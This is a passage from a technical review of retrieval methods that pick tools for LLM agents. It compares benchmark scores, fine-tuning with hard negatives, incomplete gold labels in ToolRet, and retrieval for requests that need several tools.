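| bge-large | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 32.5 | 41.5 |
| OpenSearch sparse model | 32.6 | 42.6 |
| LGAI-Embedding | 34.6 | 44.3 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 37.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 38.4 | 48.7 |

BM25 scored within half a point of MiniLM and within three points of OpenAI's small model, but nearly nine points behind Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The OpenSearch model, which uses a neural network to weight each word, did as well as OpenAI's. QZhou-Embedding scored below BM25 despite ranking high on leaderboards for ordinary search, so a high rank there does not guarantee good tool retrieval. Its low score could also result from a mismatch in input format, since many embedding models expect a particular one.

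The set-up can matter as much as the choice of model. MiniLM scored 30.0 in Sengupta and colleagues' test but 21.1 in Shi and colleagues' version, while BM25 scored about the same in both. The difference may come from the text each group gave the model to represent a tool. Sengupta and colleagues built their index from tool descriptions and dropped tools that had none, whereas many of ToolRet's full definitions contain long stretches of JSON. In *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval*, Tang, Su and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of hiding one part of a definition, such as the parameters, varied widely across datasets and retrievers.

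More recently, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) tested eight general-purpose retrievers in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, using nearly all of ToolRet's requests and fuller tool documentation. Under the original labels, BM25 had an average NDCG@10 of 39.4 over the three kinds of tool and NV-Embed-v1 had 40.3, while the Qwen3 embedding models had 42.7 (0.6 billion parameters), 44.9 (4 billion) and 45.8 (8 billion). The older retrievers' scores are close to those in ToolRet's test with instructions, so the requests here probably included instructions too.

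Newer models lead BM25 by about six points in this test, mostly because of web APIs and code functions. On customized apps, BM25 scored 44.4 and the largest Qwen3 model 43.9. The smallest Qwen3 model beat NV-Embed-v1 on average with less than a tenth of its parameters, so good retrieval can take much less compute. The largest Qwen3 model led BM25 by 47% to 40% in average completeness, about the same margin as in NDCG. For web APIs, it found the whole gold set in its first ten results for 32% of requests, compared with 24% for BM25.

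The most recent models have scores only on another benchmark, *MMEB-V3* (Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests embedding models that handle images, video and sound as well as text. According to *See the Answer, Learn to Embed* (2026), it has 35 tool-retrieval tasks, and the score is the share of requests for which the top-ranked result is correct. Five models compared in *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) scored between 29% and 48%. *OmniEVIE* (November 2026) reports 59%.

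These percentages count only the top-ranked tool, so they can't be compared with ToolRet's NDCG scores. An agent that receives ten candidates can still succeed when the right tool is ranked fourth. The percentages do show that even a strong embedding model from late 2026 often ranks the wrong tool first, or at least one that the benchmark doesn't list as correct.

### What the retrievers miss

Brand names cause one type of miss. Sengupta and colleagues reproduce a ToolRet request for rewards on the "Rewards as a Service" platform, the account's order history, and a random picture of a kitten for a charity event. The first tool's description mentions only rewards available for "the platform", and the second's mentions only orders for a "customer and account", so the most distinctive words in the request match neither description. A retriever that also uses the product or server name, as PayPal's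 does, might avoid this problem. The request also combines three unrelated needs, so its single vector has to lie somewhere between them.

Near-identical endpoints (an endpoint is a single function of an API) also cause errors. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a request to "retrieve a list of historical events that occurred on a specific calendar date". The labelled answer is `QueryHistoryToday`, but four other tools in the pool would also fulfil the request, including `Historical Events by API Ninjas` and two whose names differ only in punctuation.

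If a retriever put these five tools in the top five places in random order, the labelled tool would come first only 20% of the time and the average NDCG@10 would be 59 out of 100, even though any of the five would have served the user. The duplicates are still a problem, because they fill half of a ten-tool shortlist.

The hardest requests state a goal without naming the function needed to meet it. Sengupta and colleagues describe a request about a barbecue that calls for a weather tool, because rain would spoil an outdoor meal. The request never mentions the weather, so neither shared words nor similar meaning leads to the right tool, and finding it requires inferring that the forecast matters. Tang, Su and colleagues see a general mismatch between user requests, which describe a whole task, and tool definitions, which each describe one technical operation.

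*FitText* (2026) similarly notes that searching ToolBench with the request itself works best when the request nearly names the tool. It describes G3 requests, which combine products from different categories, as the hardest to retrieve for. Shi and colleagues' results only partly agree. The embedding model bge-large had an NDCG@10 of 34.3 on G1 requests and 29.7 on G3, but only 9.5 on G2, where all the products come from one category. Telling similar tools apart may be harder than finding tools from distant fields.

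In other cases the retriever is hard to fault. One ToolRet request asks for a grocery store near 123 Main Street with a good selection of limes for an Easter celebration. The benchmark lists three correct tools: one searches for a grocery, one lists food items with their nutrients, and one returns a random pastry recipe containing a given ingredient. A retriever that ranked a store finder first and left out the pastry recipe would lose points.

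## Training experiments with retrievers fine-tuned on tools

Fine-tuning here means further training a general-purpose embedding model on pairs of requests and the tools that serve them. Fine-tuned retrievers find far more of the right tools than general-purpose ones when the training and test data come from the same tool pool. Their advantage shrinks on other pools and disappears in some tests.

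### Contrastive training step by step

Most of these retrievers learn by contrastive training, which adjusts the model until a right tool scores above wrong ones. Each training example consists of a request, a gold tool and one or more negatives, meaning tools that count as wrong for that request. The training program computes the similarity *s* between the request's vector and each tool's. From these similarities it calculates the InfoNCE loss:

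```
p    = exp(s_gold / τ) / ( exp(s_gold / τ) + sum over negatives of exp(s_neg / τ) )
loss = −ln(p)
```

The value *p* is the probability the model assigns to the gold tool among the tools in the example. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program calculates how each weight affects the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This moves the request's vector closer to the gold tool's and further from those of the negatives. Training repeats this over tens of thousands of examples.

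The temperature, τ, sets how much a small difference in similarity matters. Chen and Liao (2026), in *RATED*, use a temperature of 0.05, which multiplies every similarity by 20. With the gold tool at a similarity of 0.80, a single negative then gives these results:

| Negative | Similarity | Probability of the gold tool | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tool | 0.20 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 |
| Similar but wrong tool | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
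| Equivalent tool missing from the gold set | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

In the second row, dividing the difference of 0.10 by the temperature gives 2. The gold tool so gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the negative, and its probability is 7.4/8.4, or about 0.88. At a temperature of 1, the same difference would give a probability of 0.52.

The model learns almost nothing from the unrelated tool, because it already ranks that tool far below the gold tool. It can learn more from a similar but wrong tool, and even more from several of them. With ten negatives at 0.70, the gold tool's probability drops to 0.42.

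The third row shows the effect of an error in the training data. The equivalent tool would serve the user just as well, but the program treats it as wrong. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its probability, which is 0.50 for the equivalent tool and 0.12 for the similar but wrong tool. It therefore pushes the valid tool away about four times as hard as the wrong one.

### How researchers find hard negatives

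Random tools make weak negatives, since most have nothing to do with the request. Researchers therefore look for hard negatives, which resemble the gold tool. *MagicSelector* (2026), from the phone maker HONOR, describes a typical procedure:

1. Train a first version of the model with random negatives.
2. Use that model to rank tools for every training request.
3. Remove the gold tools from each ranking.
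4. Take the highest-ranked tools that remain as the new negatives.
5. Train the model again, and repeat the cycle if it still helps.

Other groups used a different model for the ranking. Shi and colleagues used NV-Embed-v1 to pick the negatives for their training data (ten per request according to the paper's text, five according to its statistics). Chen and Liao combined negatives from a similarity search with random ones. They also used the gold tools of the other requests in the same batch as negatives, which required no extra encoding because the program had already computed their vectors.

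Equivalent tools cause trouble in step 4. Removing the gold tools keeps only labelled tools from becoming negatives, and an unlabelled equivalent is likely to be at the top of what remains. For the historical events request that Zhu and colleagues describe, four unlabelled tools would do the same job as the labelled one. If all five had the same similarity to the request and the four became negatives, the labelled tool's probability would be 0.20. The model could lower its loss only by learning a difference that does not matter to the user, such as the punctuation in a name.

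Discarding every candidate that scores about as high as the gold tool would avoid this, but it would also discard some of the most useful negatives. For a request to create an issue, `delete_issue` may score nearly as high as `create_issue`, and the model needs to learn to tell them apart.

Shi and colleagues accept that their pool contains overlapping tools, but argue that the original label usually marks the most suitable one. For example, a request for news in Chinese fits a search tool with a language setting better than one without. This argument is reasonable when the labeller had seen the alternatives, but in ToolBench, ChatGPT chose from only a few APIs at a time.

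A result from Qin and colleagues also suggests that many labelled APIs have substitutes. Their agent completed 66.7% of ToolBench tasks with the labelled APIs and 67.3% with the top five APIs from their fine-tuned retriever. The difference is too small to show that the retrieved APIs were better, but the agent did no worse on average even though the retriever had missed some labelled APIs. Qin and colleagues attribute this to similar APIs that could often replace the labelled ones.

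### Scores on familiar tools

Qin and colleagues built that retriever in 2023 by fine-tuning BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on the nearly 200,000 ToolBench pairs, with a few sampled APIs as negatives. The table gives NDCG@5, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the three types of request. Ada is OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, then a popular commercial embedding model.

| Retriever | G1 | G2 | G3 | Average |
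|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 17.0 |
| Ada | 58.8 | 30.7 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-base | 89.7 | 77.9 | 87.1 | 84.9 |

A small model with the right training data thus scored almost twice as high as a commercial one. Newer base models still need such training. In *MagicSelector*, fine-tuning raised the ToolBench score of Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a much larger model, from 38.0 to 87.1.

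Standard contrastive training uses one correct tool at a time, although many requests need several. *Towards Completeness-Oriented Tool Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants the value of five ounces of gold plus a million Amazon shares in Chinese yuan. The request requires a gold price, a share price and an exchange rate, but a retriever that only compares texts may return several share-price tools and no exchange-rate tool. The paper's method, COLT, adds a second stage of training that uses data on which tools occur together.

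The first stage is ordinary contrastive training on the text of requests and tools. The second stage builds graphs that link requests, tools and "scenes", which are the sets of gold tools. It then updates every vector by adding the vectors of its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours with many links, and repeats this up to three times. Two tools that serve many of the same requests therefore end up with more similar vectors, even if their definitions have little in common. The training loss covers all the gold tools of a request, so ranking one of them very high and neglecting the rest does little to reduce it.

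Qu and colleagues tested COLT on several base models. These are the results for Contriever, an embedding model trained for ordinary search, on G3 requests and a pool of 1,419 tools:

| Retriever | Recall@5 | Completeness@5 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 35.9% | 9.8% |
| Contriever without tool training | 38.6% | 11.4% |
| Contriever after the first stage | 80.1% | 60.9% |
| Contriever after both stages (COLT) | 85.5% | 68.5% |

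The first stage, which uses text, accounts for most of the improvement. The second helps more on G2 requests, where it raised completeness@5 from 48.3% to 70.1%, but it cannot replace the first. Qu and colleagues removed each stage in turn and measured completeness on G3 with a shortlist exactly as long as the gold set. COLT's score fell from 49.8% to 19.6% without the first stage and to 36.9% without the second.

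These tests are easier than retrieval in practice. Qu and colleagues set aside a random 10% of the requests for testing, so the test covers tools that also appear in the training data. With at least two gold tools per request, the average G3 tool appears in 30 or more training examples. The ToolBench prompt also asked ChatGPT for ten requests at a time about the same few APIs, so after a random split, almost every test request has others from the same batch in the training data. A high score therefore shows that the retriever can recognise new wordings of familiar needs, but gives little information about how well it would retrieve a tool that has no training requests.

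### Training on several sources

Shi and colleagues assembled a broader training set of 205,826 requests from ToolBench, ToolACE and APIGen. The requests average 2.3 gold tools, and each has an instruction written the same way as ToolRet's. The team trained four embedding models on this set and tested them on ToolRet. The best result came from bge-large, whose NDCG@10 rose from 23.0 to 33.0 and completeness@10 from 22.9% to 32.0%.

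The same three sources supply 3,100 of ToolRet's 7,615 test requests, all for web APIs, so the other two kinds of tool test transfer to other datasets. The next table gives NDCG@10 for bge-large. The paper appears to have swapped its headings for web APIs and code functions, since the untrained scores under each match the other's column in the main results. The table corrects this.

| Kind of tool | Test requests from the training sources | Untrained | Trained on requests alone | Trained on requests with instructions |
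|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web APIs | 63% | 24.5 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| Code functions | 0% | 18.9 | 23.4 | 25.1 |
| Customized apps | 0% | 25.7 | 37.3 | 41.7 |

Retrieval improved the most for customized apps, even though none of their requests came from a training source. The other three models also improved on both unfamiliar kinds. These gains are good evidence that a retriever can learn something general about matching requests to tools, beyond the contents of one pool.

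The meaning of the last column depends on whether the trained models received instructions at test time, which the results table does not specify. If they did, the trained model's average of 33.0 should be compared with the untrained model's average with instructions, which was higher at 38.5. The version trained on requests alone avoids most of this doubt, and its average still rose by 7.5 points.

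Gains were much larger on some of the familiar data. Training raised bge-large's score from 34.3 to 71.1 on ToolBench's G1 requests and from 29.7 to 67.9 on G3. If the web API score is an average over requests, the 1,100 ToolBench requests account for about four fifths of the gain on web APIs, and the remaining web requests improved by only about two points.

G2 is an exception, where the score rose only from 9.5 to 18.1. Qin and colleagues' retriever had scored 77.9 on G2 requests. ToolRet's pool is larger, but the G1 and G3 scores are much higher despite that, so an error in ToolRet's G2 labels may explain the low G2 score.

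Two later projects report higher scores on ToolRet. *Tools are under-documented* (2026) presents an embedding model, Tool-Embed, trained on 50,000 examples, and a reranker, Tool-Rank, trained on 200,000. Both were trained on tool definitions that language models had expanded, and the paper reports the best results at the time on ToolRet and on a version of it with expanded definitions. Because the training and the definitions changed together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

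*MagicSelector* started from a stronger base model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Fine-tuning raised the model's NDCG@10 on ToolRet from 45.5 to 54.2 and its completeness@10 from 47.3% to 53.7%. Adding a fine-tuned reranker raised NDCG@10 to 59.4, and adding a model that splits requests into subtasks raised it to 59.9. All these tests used ToolRet's instructions, which hint at the answers, but the comparison before and after training is still fair because both versions received them. With all these components, the shortlist of ten still lacked at least one labelled tool for about 41% of requests.

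### Moving to a new pool

COLT did far worse on ToolRet than in its own tests. Its NDCG@10 was 19.3, against 22.3 for BM25, and it found the whole gold set for 20.3% of requests, against 22.2% for BM25. Its weakest category was web APIs, which include ToolBench, at 15.4. Contriever, one of COLT's possible starting points, scored 17.8 without training on tools. If Shi and colleagues tested a version built on Contriever, two stages of tool training added only about 1.5 points on this pool.

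The pools differ in several ways, so the result does not isolate a single cause. ToolRet has 30 times as many tools as COLT's G3 test, and its tool definitions use different formats. *Tool Graph Retriever* (2025) attributes much of the ToolBench retriever's lead on its own benchmark to document format, arguing that only a model trained on such documents fits them well. If so, a fine-tuned model learns partly how one marketplace's documentation is written. It may also learn which of several equivalent tools tends to be labelled correct.

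Qin and colleagues also tested their retriever outside ToolBench, on APIBench, a set of requests for machine-learning models from three libraries. Each request has one correct API, and the table gives the share of requests for which an agent called that API. Gorilla is an agent trained on APIBench, and ToolLLaMA is Qin and colleagues' agent.

| Agent and source of APIs | HuggingFace | TorchHub | TensorHub |
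|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA with the fine-tuned retriever | 17% | 51% | 41% |
| Gorilla with BM25 | 16% | 50% | 42% |
| ToolLLaMA with the correct API supplied | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| Gorilla with the correct API supplied | 89% | 93% | 94% |

Both agents can usually write the call once they have the right API, so the low figures in the first two rows come mainly from retrieval. On ToolBench, the fine-tuned retriever scored 84.9 and BM25 scored 17.0. Here the two appear about equal, although the comparison is indirect because the agents differ. Some of the misses may be harmless, since HuggingFace hosts many models that do the same job.

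In a cleaner test, Chen and Liao collected 5,172 tools from four platforms for building agents. They had Gemma-3-1b, a very small language model, write 10 to 20 requests for each tool, for a total of 69,501. They fine-tuned DRAGON, a general-purpose embedding model, on these requests. For a second test set, they took requests from ToolBench and matched them to tools in the new pool. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, where a request scores 1 if the first correct tool is at the top of the list, 0.5 if it is second, 0.33 if it is third, and so on.

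| Retriever | Synthetic requests | ToolBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.235 | 0.169 |
| ToolBench retriever of 2023 | 0.724 | 0.406 |
| DRAGON, untrained | 0.751 | 0.518 |
| DRAGON, fine-tuned | 0.845 | 0.618 |
| SPLADE-v3 (neural word weighting) | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI Ada | 0.790 | 0.670 |

The ToolBench retriever was trained on requests from the dataset used in the last column, but with different tools as the answers. Training on these requests was not enough once the tools changed, and the retriever scored well below Ada, which it had beaten by almost 40 NDCG points on ToolBench's own pool.

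Fine-tuning on the new pool's own tools helped DRAGON about equally on both sets of requests, which suggests that synthetic requests can prepare a retriever for requests from another source. Ada still did better on the ToolBench requests without any such training. ChatGPT wrote these requests, although Chen and Liao call them real-world queries. Their labels may also favour embedding models, because a tool could count as correct only if the embedding model GTE-Large ranked it in its top five. That bias might explain part of BM25's very low score, but it does not explain why the ToolBench retriever, which is also an embedding model, trailed DRAGON without fine-tuning.

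*MagicSelector* has the most encouraging result for unseen tools. It introduces MTDTool, a benchmark of conversations with a phone assistant that has 237 tools, and separates test requests in domains seen during training from those in domains left out. The first search always used the same untrained embedding model, so only the reranker changed.

| Reranker | NDCG@10, familiar domains | NDCG@10, new domains |
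|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B, untrained | 82.4 | 77.5 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning raised scores by 14.5 points on familiar domains and 16.0 on new ones, so the model evidently learned more than a list of particular tools. However, the same pipeline generated the training and test conversations, and the pool is very small. The experiment tests new tools within one product, which may be what a company with a consistent documentation style needs. APIBench and ToolRet better represent an agent that connects to other people's servers.

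### New tools, changed APIs and the cost of retraining

A developer can add a tool to an embedding retriever without retraining it, by converting the new definition into a vector and storing it. Chen and Liao's system allows this, but they leave testing it with newly added tools to future work. COLT has difficulty with new tools because they have no training requests and therefore no links in its graphs. A new tool keeps a vector based on its text alone, while the second stage has already moved established tools closer to the requests they serve.

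Other sources of usage data can also put new tools at a disadvantage. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (2026) found that when only some tools in a pool carry examples of past requests, the tools without examples become harder to retrieve.

There is even less evidence on changed APIs, because none of these experiments rewrote an API's definition after training and retested the retriever. Encoding the new definition would update the tool's vector, but the retriever's weights would still reflect the old pairs of requests and tools. How much that matters would have to be tested.

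Chen and Liao do study one kind of change, in which a tool stops working. They leave the embedding model unchanged and reorder only its top ten candidates. After each call, the system records whether the tool succeeded and updates a small statistical model for that tool, which predicts success from the request's vector. Every new result reduces the weight of that tool's older results by 5%, so a result loses half its influence after about 14 further calls. The final ranking gives 75% of the weight to text similarity, 15% to this record of past calls, and 10% to a fixed reliability score based on the tool's documentation and source.

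In a simulation where 30% of the required tools had failed, the system chose a broken tool 2.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% when it ignored the results of calls. The share of steps in which it chose a correct, working tool rose only from 78.7% to 82.1%, because avoiding a broken tool does not help much if the replacement is wrong or the only correct tool has failed.

When a pool changes enough to require retraining, writing the training requests is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Chen and Liao trained their model in a single pass over about 70,000 pairs on one consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory. At 10 to 20 requests per tool, Arcade's catalogue of 8,252 tools would need between 80,000 and 165,000 requests, and someone would have to check that the labels do not mark equivalent tools as negatives.

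Retraining the tool encoder makes the stored vectors obsolete, because vectors from the old and new versions are not comparable. The developer has to re-encode every tool definition before switching over, which means processing about 1.76 million tokens for Arcade's catalogue. Training only the request encoder would avoid this step, but the models that Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned that way did poorly on new queries.

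## Rechecking the benchmark labels

A benchmark counts a retrieved tool as correct only if it is in the request's gold set, and many gold sets leave out tools that would work just as well. In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues added such tools to the labels for ToolRet's requests. Every retriever's score rose, and fine-tuned retrievers lost part of their lead. Adding almost any labels would raise the scores, but the drop in the fine-tuned retrievers' lead may depend on how the researchers searched for substitutes.

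### Why gold sets are incomplete

ChatGPT wrote each ToolBench request for a few sampled APIs and chose the labels from those, so nobody searched the other 16,000 for alternatives. When testing agents, Qin and colleagues considered it infeasible to specify one correct series of calls, since a request can have endless solutions. They had ChatGPT judge whether the agent had completed the task instead. A retrieval test has no completed task to judge, so it relies on the labels from the sampled APIs.

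Merging datasets made the gaps larger, because each ToolRet request kept only the labels from its own dataset. For example, the pool holds four unlabelled tools that do the same job as `QueryHistoryToday`, the labelled tool for the request about historical events on a given date. A retriever that ranked these four first and the labelled tool 11th would score zero on every metric at k = 10.

It is less clear how common such duplicates are in live pools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 MCP servers, of which 195 started. Afsar found no near-duplicates on different servers among their 2,766 tools, but the comparison used shared words, so it would miss equivalent tools described in different words. A sample of 195 servers from a registry of 24,135 would also seldom include two that offer the same service.

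### How the recheck worked

Zhu and colleagues used 7,360 ToolRet requests and expanded tool documentation. Their procedure had four steps:

1. **Split the request.** DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, divided each request into as many parts as it had gold tools. The model saw the gold tools' documentation, and its prompt told it to word each part as closely to that documentation as possible without naming the tool.
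2. **Find and check substitutes.** Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved 20 candidates for each part. GPT-4o-mini compared each candidate with the gold tool and accepted it if it did the same job, or rejected it if in doubt.
3. **Check combinations.** A program formed every combination of one accepted tool per part. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each combination covered the whole request and whether its tools could work together.
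4. **Score against the best match.** For each metric, a program scored the retriever's ranking against every valid combination and kept the highest score.

The third step matters when one tool needs another's output. For the login-bug request, a tool that lists Microsoft Teams channels does the same kind of job as `slack_list_channels`, but its channel IDs can't be used to post to Slack.

The procedure found at least one substitute for 67.9% of the parts. The average number of valid combinations per request rose from one to 5.3, and 75.2% of requests gained at least one combination. On the new benchmark, ToolEQ, a retriever would get a full score if it ranked the five historical-events tools in the top five places, in any order.

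### How scores changed

The table gives NDCG@10, averaged over web APIs, code functions and customized apps. The last two models are fine-tuned on tools, and the other eight are general-purpose.

| Retriever | Original labels | ToolEQ | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM-7B | 31.8 | 36.8 | 5.0 |
| e5-mistral-7b | 39.1 | 45.5 | 6.3 |
| BM25 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 4.6 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 42.2 | 47.8 | 5.6 |
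| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 42.7 | 50.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 44.9 | 53.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 |
| Tool-Embed-0.6B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 5.5 |
| Tool-Embed-4B | 52.0 | 57.1 | 5.1 |

The general-purpose retrievers' scores rose by 6.5 points on average. The ranking barely changed, so a developer choosing among these models would make much the same choice with either set of labels.

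Most failures also remain under the new labels. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's average completeness@10 rose from 47% to 52%, which removes only about a tenth of its apparent failures. For web APIs, its top ten results still contained no complete valid combination for 63% of requests.

Scores could not fall after the recheck, because the new score is the best across all valid combinations, and the original gold set is always one of them. Wrong labels would also raise scores. Suppose a retriever has a 50% chance of putting the labelled tool in its top ten, and the checkers mistakenly accept four other tools, each with an independent 20% chance of appearing there. The retriever's measured success rises to about 80%, although its results are no more useful to the user.

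Zhu and colleagues offer a partial control. Among requests with at least one substitute, Qwen3-Embedding-4B put the best-ranked substitute in its top ten for 79.4% of requests and a random wrong tool for only 9.2%. But this compares the best of several substitutes with a single wrong tool, and the substitutes came from the same model's search results. A better control would add an equal number of rejected candidates to the labels and measure how much scores rose.

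### Whether fine-tuning gains are partly an illusion

Every retriever scores higher with the extra labels, so the differences between retrievers are more informative than the overall rise. Tool-Embed-0.6B's lead over the Qwen3 model of the same size shrank from 6.4 points to 4.5, and Tool-Embed-4B's from 7.2 to 3.8. On code functions, Tool-Embed-4B went from 2.1 points ahead to 0.3 behind. Zhu and colleagues conclude that 30% to 47% of the reported gain came from learning to prefer the labelled tool over its equivalents.

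The choice of search model could also explain the fine-tuned models' smaller lead. The two fine-tuned models rose by 5.5 and 5.1 points, about the same as the average of 5.5 for the five general-purpose retrievers outside the Qwen3 family. Their lead shrank because the Qwen3 models rose more, by 7.5 to 8.5 points. Every substitute had to be among the top 20 results from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, so nobody checked valid tools that only NV-Embed-v1 would have found. The new labels may therefore favour Qwen3 models.

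Zhu and colleagues applied their procedure to SkillRet, a benchmark for retrieving skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task), and the results bear on both explanations. The Qwen3 models gained no more there than other models did, which counts against a general bias towards Qwen3. But fine-tuned models also mostly kept their advantage.

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SkillReason*, used a fairer way to find substitutes. They pooled the top five results from all 12 retrievers they were testing, and a language model judged which unlabelled skills would also work, so each retriever's suggestions could be counted as correct. The table shows how far fine-tuned models led Qwen3 models of the same size in the two rechecks.

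| Recheck | Fine-tuned model | Metric | Lead with original labels | Lead with added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, tools | Tool-Embed-0.6B | NDCG@10 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, tools | Tool-Embed-4B | NDCG@10 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, skills | SkillRet-0.6B | NDCG@10 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, skills | SkillRet-8B | NDCG@10 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues, skills | SkillRet-0.6B | Recall@5 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
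| Jiang and colleagues, skills | SkillReason-4B | Recall@5 | 16.9 | 16.8 |

*Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes a similar exercise outside agent research, for a contest to match sentences from job advertisements to a list of 13,939 occupational skills. Grading the unlabelled answers put the top entries further ahead of the baselines, so missing labels don't always exaggerate the benefits of better models. For tools, a recheck that pools candidates from all the retrievers would show whether the smaller lead is real.

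### Whether the substitutes work

Language models judged the substitutes from documentation, without running the tools. The prompts Zhu and colleagues print are also less strict than the checks they describe. According to the main text, the second step confirms that the request supplies the inputs a substitute needs, but the prompt doesn't mention inputs. The third step is supposed to reject combinations that pass IDs or login tokens between platforms. Its prompt instead has the model assume, without verifying, that such values get passed along, so the model might accept the Teams tool in the login-bug example. The paper describes a procedure for two human reviewers to check a sample but gives no error rate.

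Another benchmark, *ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), collected 2,375 MCP tools and accepted any tool from a set of equivalents as correct. A language model proposed 145 sets, and the researchers kept 95 after testing them against actual requests and having people review the borderline cases. One proposed set paired tools that list notes in Notion and in HackMD, two separate document services. The descriptions were similar, but the Notion tool can't help a user who asks for documents in HackMD. Zhu and colleagues' first step could lead to the same mistake because it removes provider names, although the third step shows the model the original request.

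Zhu and colleagues tested some substitutes by giving them to an agent on 568 ToolBench tasks. In all six task categories, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher with substituted combinations than with the labelled APIs. It was also 1.0 to 6.9 points higher than with APIs from the ToolBench retriever. With an average of 95 tasks per category, the advantage over the labelled APIs is about three to six tasks in each.

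This is the best evidence that many of the substitutes are usable, which is all Zhu and colleagues claim. It would be surprising if the substitutes really suited the tasks better than the APIs ChatGPT wrote those tasks for. Some labelled APIs may simply have stopped working. *StableToolBench* (2024) attributes many failures in attempts to reproduce ToolBench results to expired APIs, network problems and failed logins. The test provides no evidence about code functions or customized apps.

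Substitute tools may not work either. Of the 400 servers in Afsar's sample, 150 failed to start and another 53 needed login credentials. An agent can't use a tool whose server does not run, even if the tool's definition matches the request.

### Splitting requests with the answers known

Zhu and colleagues also searched separately for each part of the requests split in the first step, then merged the rankings. This raised Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's NDCG@10 on ToolEQ from 50.2 to 62.9. They call this result an upper bound because the model that split the requests was given the number of tools each one needed and those tools' documentation. They think the gain shows that combining several needs in one request causes much of the remaining error.

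The breakdown by kind of tool fits this explanation poorly. The score rose by 30.9 points for code functions, 5.1 for customized apps and 1.9 for web APIs. On code functions, the model's recall (62%) and completeness (60%) are nearly equal under the original labels, which suggests that most of these requests have only one gold tool. Such requests leave little to split, so most of the gain must come from rewording them to resemble the answer's documentation. Web API requests more often need several tools, but this model gained least on them. The largest Qwen3 model did gain about 13 points on web APIs, so splitting may help some retrievers, but the experiment can't separate the effect of splitting from that of rewording.

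### Which tools should count as correct

Shi and colleagues anticipated the objection about equivalent tools when they published ToolRet in 2025. They replied that people normally choose the most suitable tool, so a retriever should find that one. They pointed out that tools can differ in their parameters, such as the language setting mentioned earlier, and in their scope, as a medical search tool and a general news search do.

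Finding the best tool is a sound goal for retrieval, but the labels don't reliably identify that tool, because the original labellers did not compare tools across the datasets that ToolRet later merged.

Accepting any valid tool makes sense when the provider doesn't matter to the user, as with the historical events. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu et al., 2025) uses ten groups of five interchangeable APIs for jobs such as weather forecasts and translation, with requests that any API in the group could answer. Marking only one of the five as correct would penalise a retriever for choosing an equally valid API. The APIs may still differ in speed, price or reliability, but a gold set based only on documentation does not reflect those differences.

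A stricter standard fits requests that depend on a particular account, platform or setting. A company that tracks bugs on GitHub can't find them with a GitLab search tool, however similar the two tools' definitions are. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting scores under both the original and the expanded labels. Developers can give more weight to the expanded score if their pool has several usable providers for each job. If their company has approved only one tool for each job, they need the exact match.

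## Comparisons on requests that need several tools

In October 2026, Zhang compared nine retrievers on requests that mostly need several tools. On one of the two test pools, seven found the complete set of tools for fewer than 10% of requests. The remaining two did better, but one needed labelled training requests from the same pool and the other took about five minutes per request.

### How one missing tool stops a task

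Some tools need an input that only another tool can supply, such as the Slack channel ID in the login-bug request. *In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to follow every EDM artist on Spotify with at least 1,000 followers. The tool that follows an artist needs the artist's ID and an access token, a temporary code proving that the user has logged in. A search tool supplies the IDs and a login tool supplies the token. The agent can't guess either value, so it can't follow any artists if the shortlist lacks the login tool.

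*Tool Graph Retriever* illustrates the same problem with a request to update an email address. The retriever finds the tool that changes account details but misses the two that check the user's credentials and log the user in.

### How completeness falls as requests need more tools

Zhang first divided ToolRet's requests by the number of tools in the gold set. The retrievers received no instruction and searched only the tools from each request's own dataset, which makes the scores higher than they would be on the merged pool. The table gives completeness@10.

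| Retriever | 1 tool | 2 tools | 3 tools | 4 or more | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base | 67.2% | 42.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 50.7% |
| e5-base | 63.5% | 40.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 48.1% |
| COLT, first stage only | 64.2% | 52.5% | 23.4% | 12.9% | 52.3% |
| Decomposition | 66.4% | 45.0% | 23.3% | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Graph-of-Skills, without a language model | 58.3% | 25.5% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 40.2% |

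The first two are small general-purpose embedding models. Decomposition uses a language model to split the request into parts, then searches for each part with bge-base. Graph-of-Skills follows links between tools that depend on each other.

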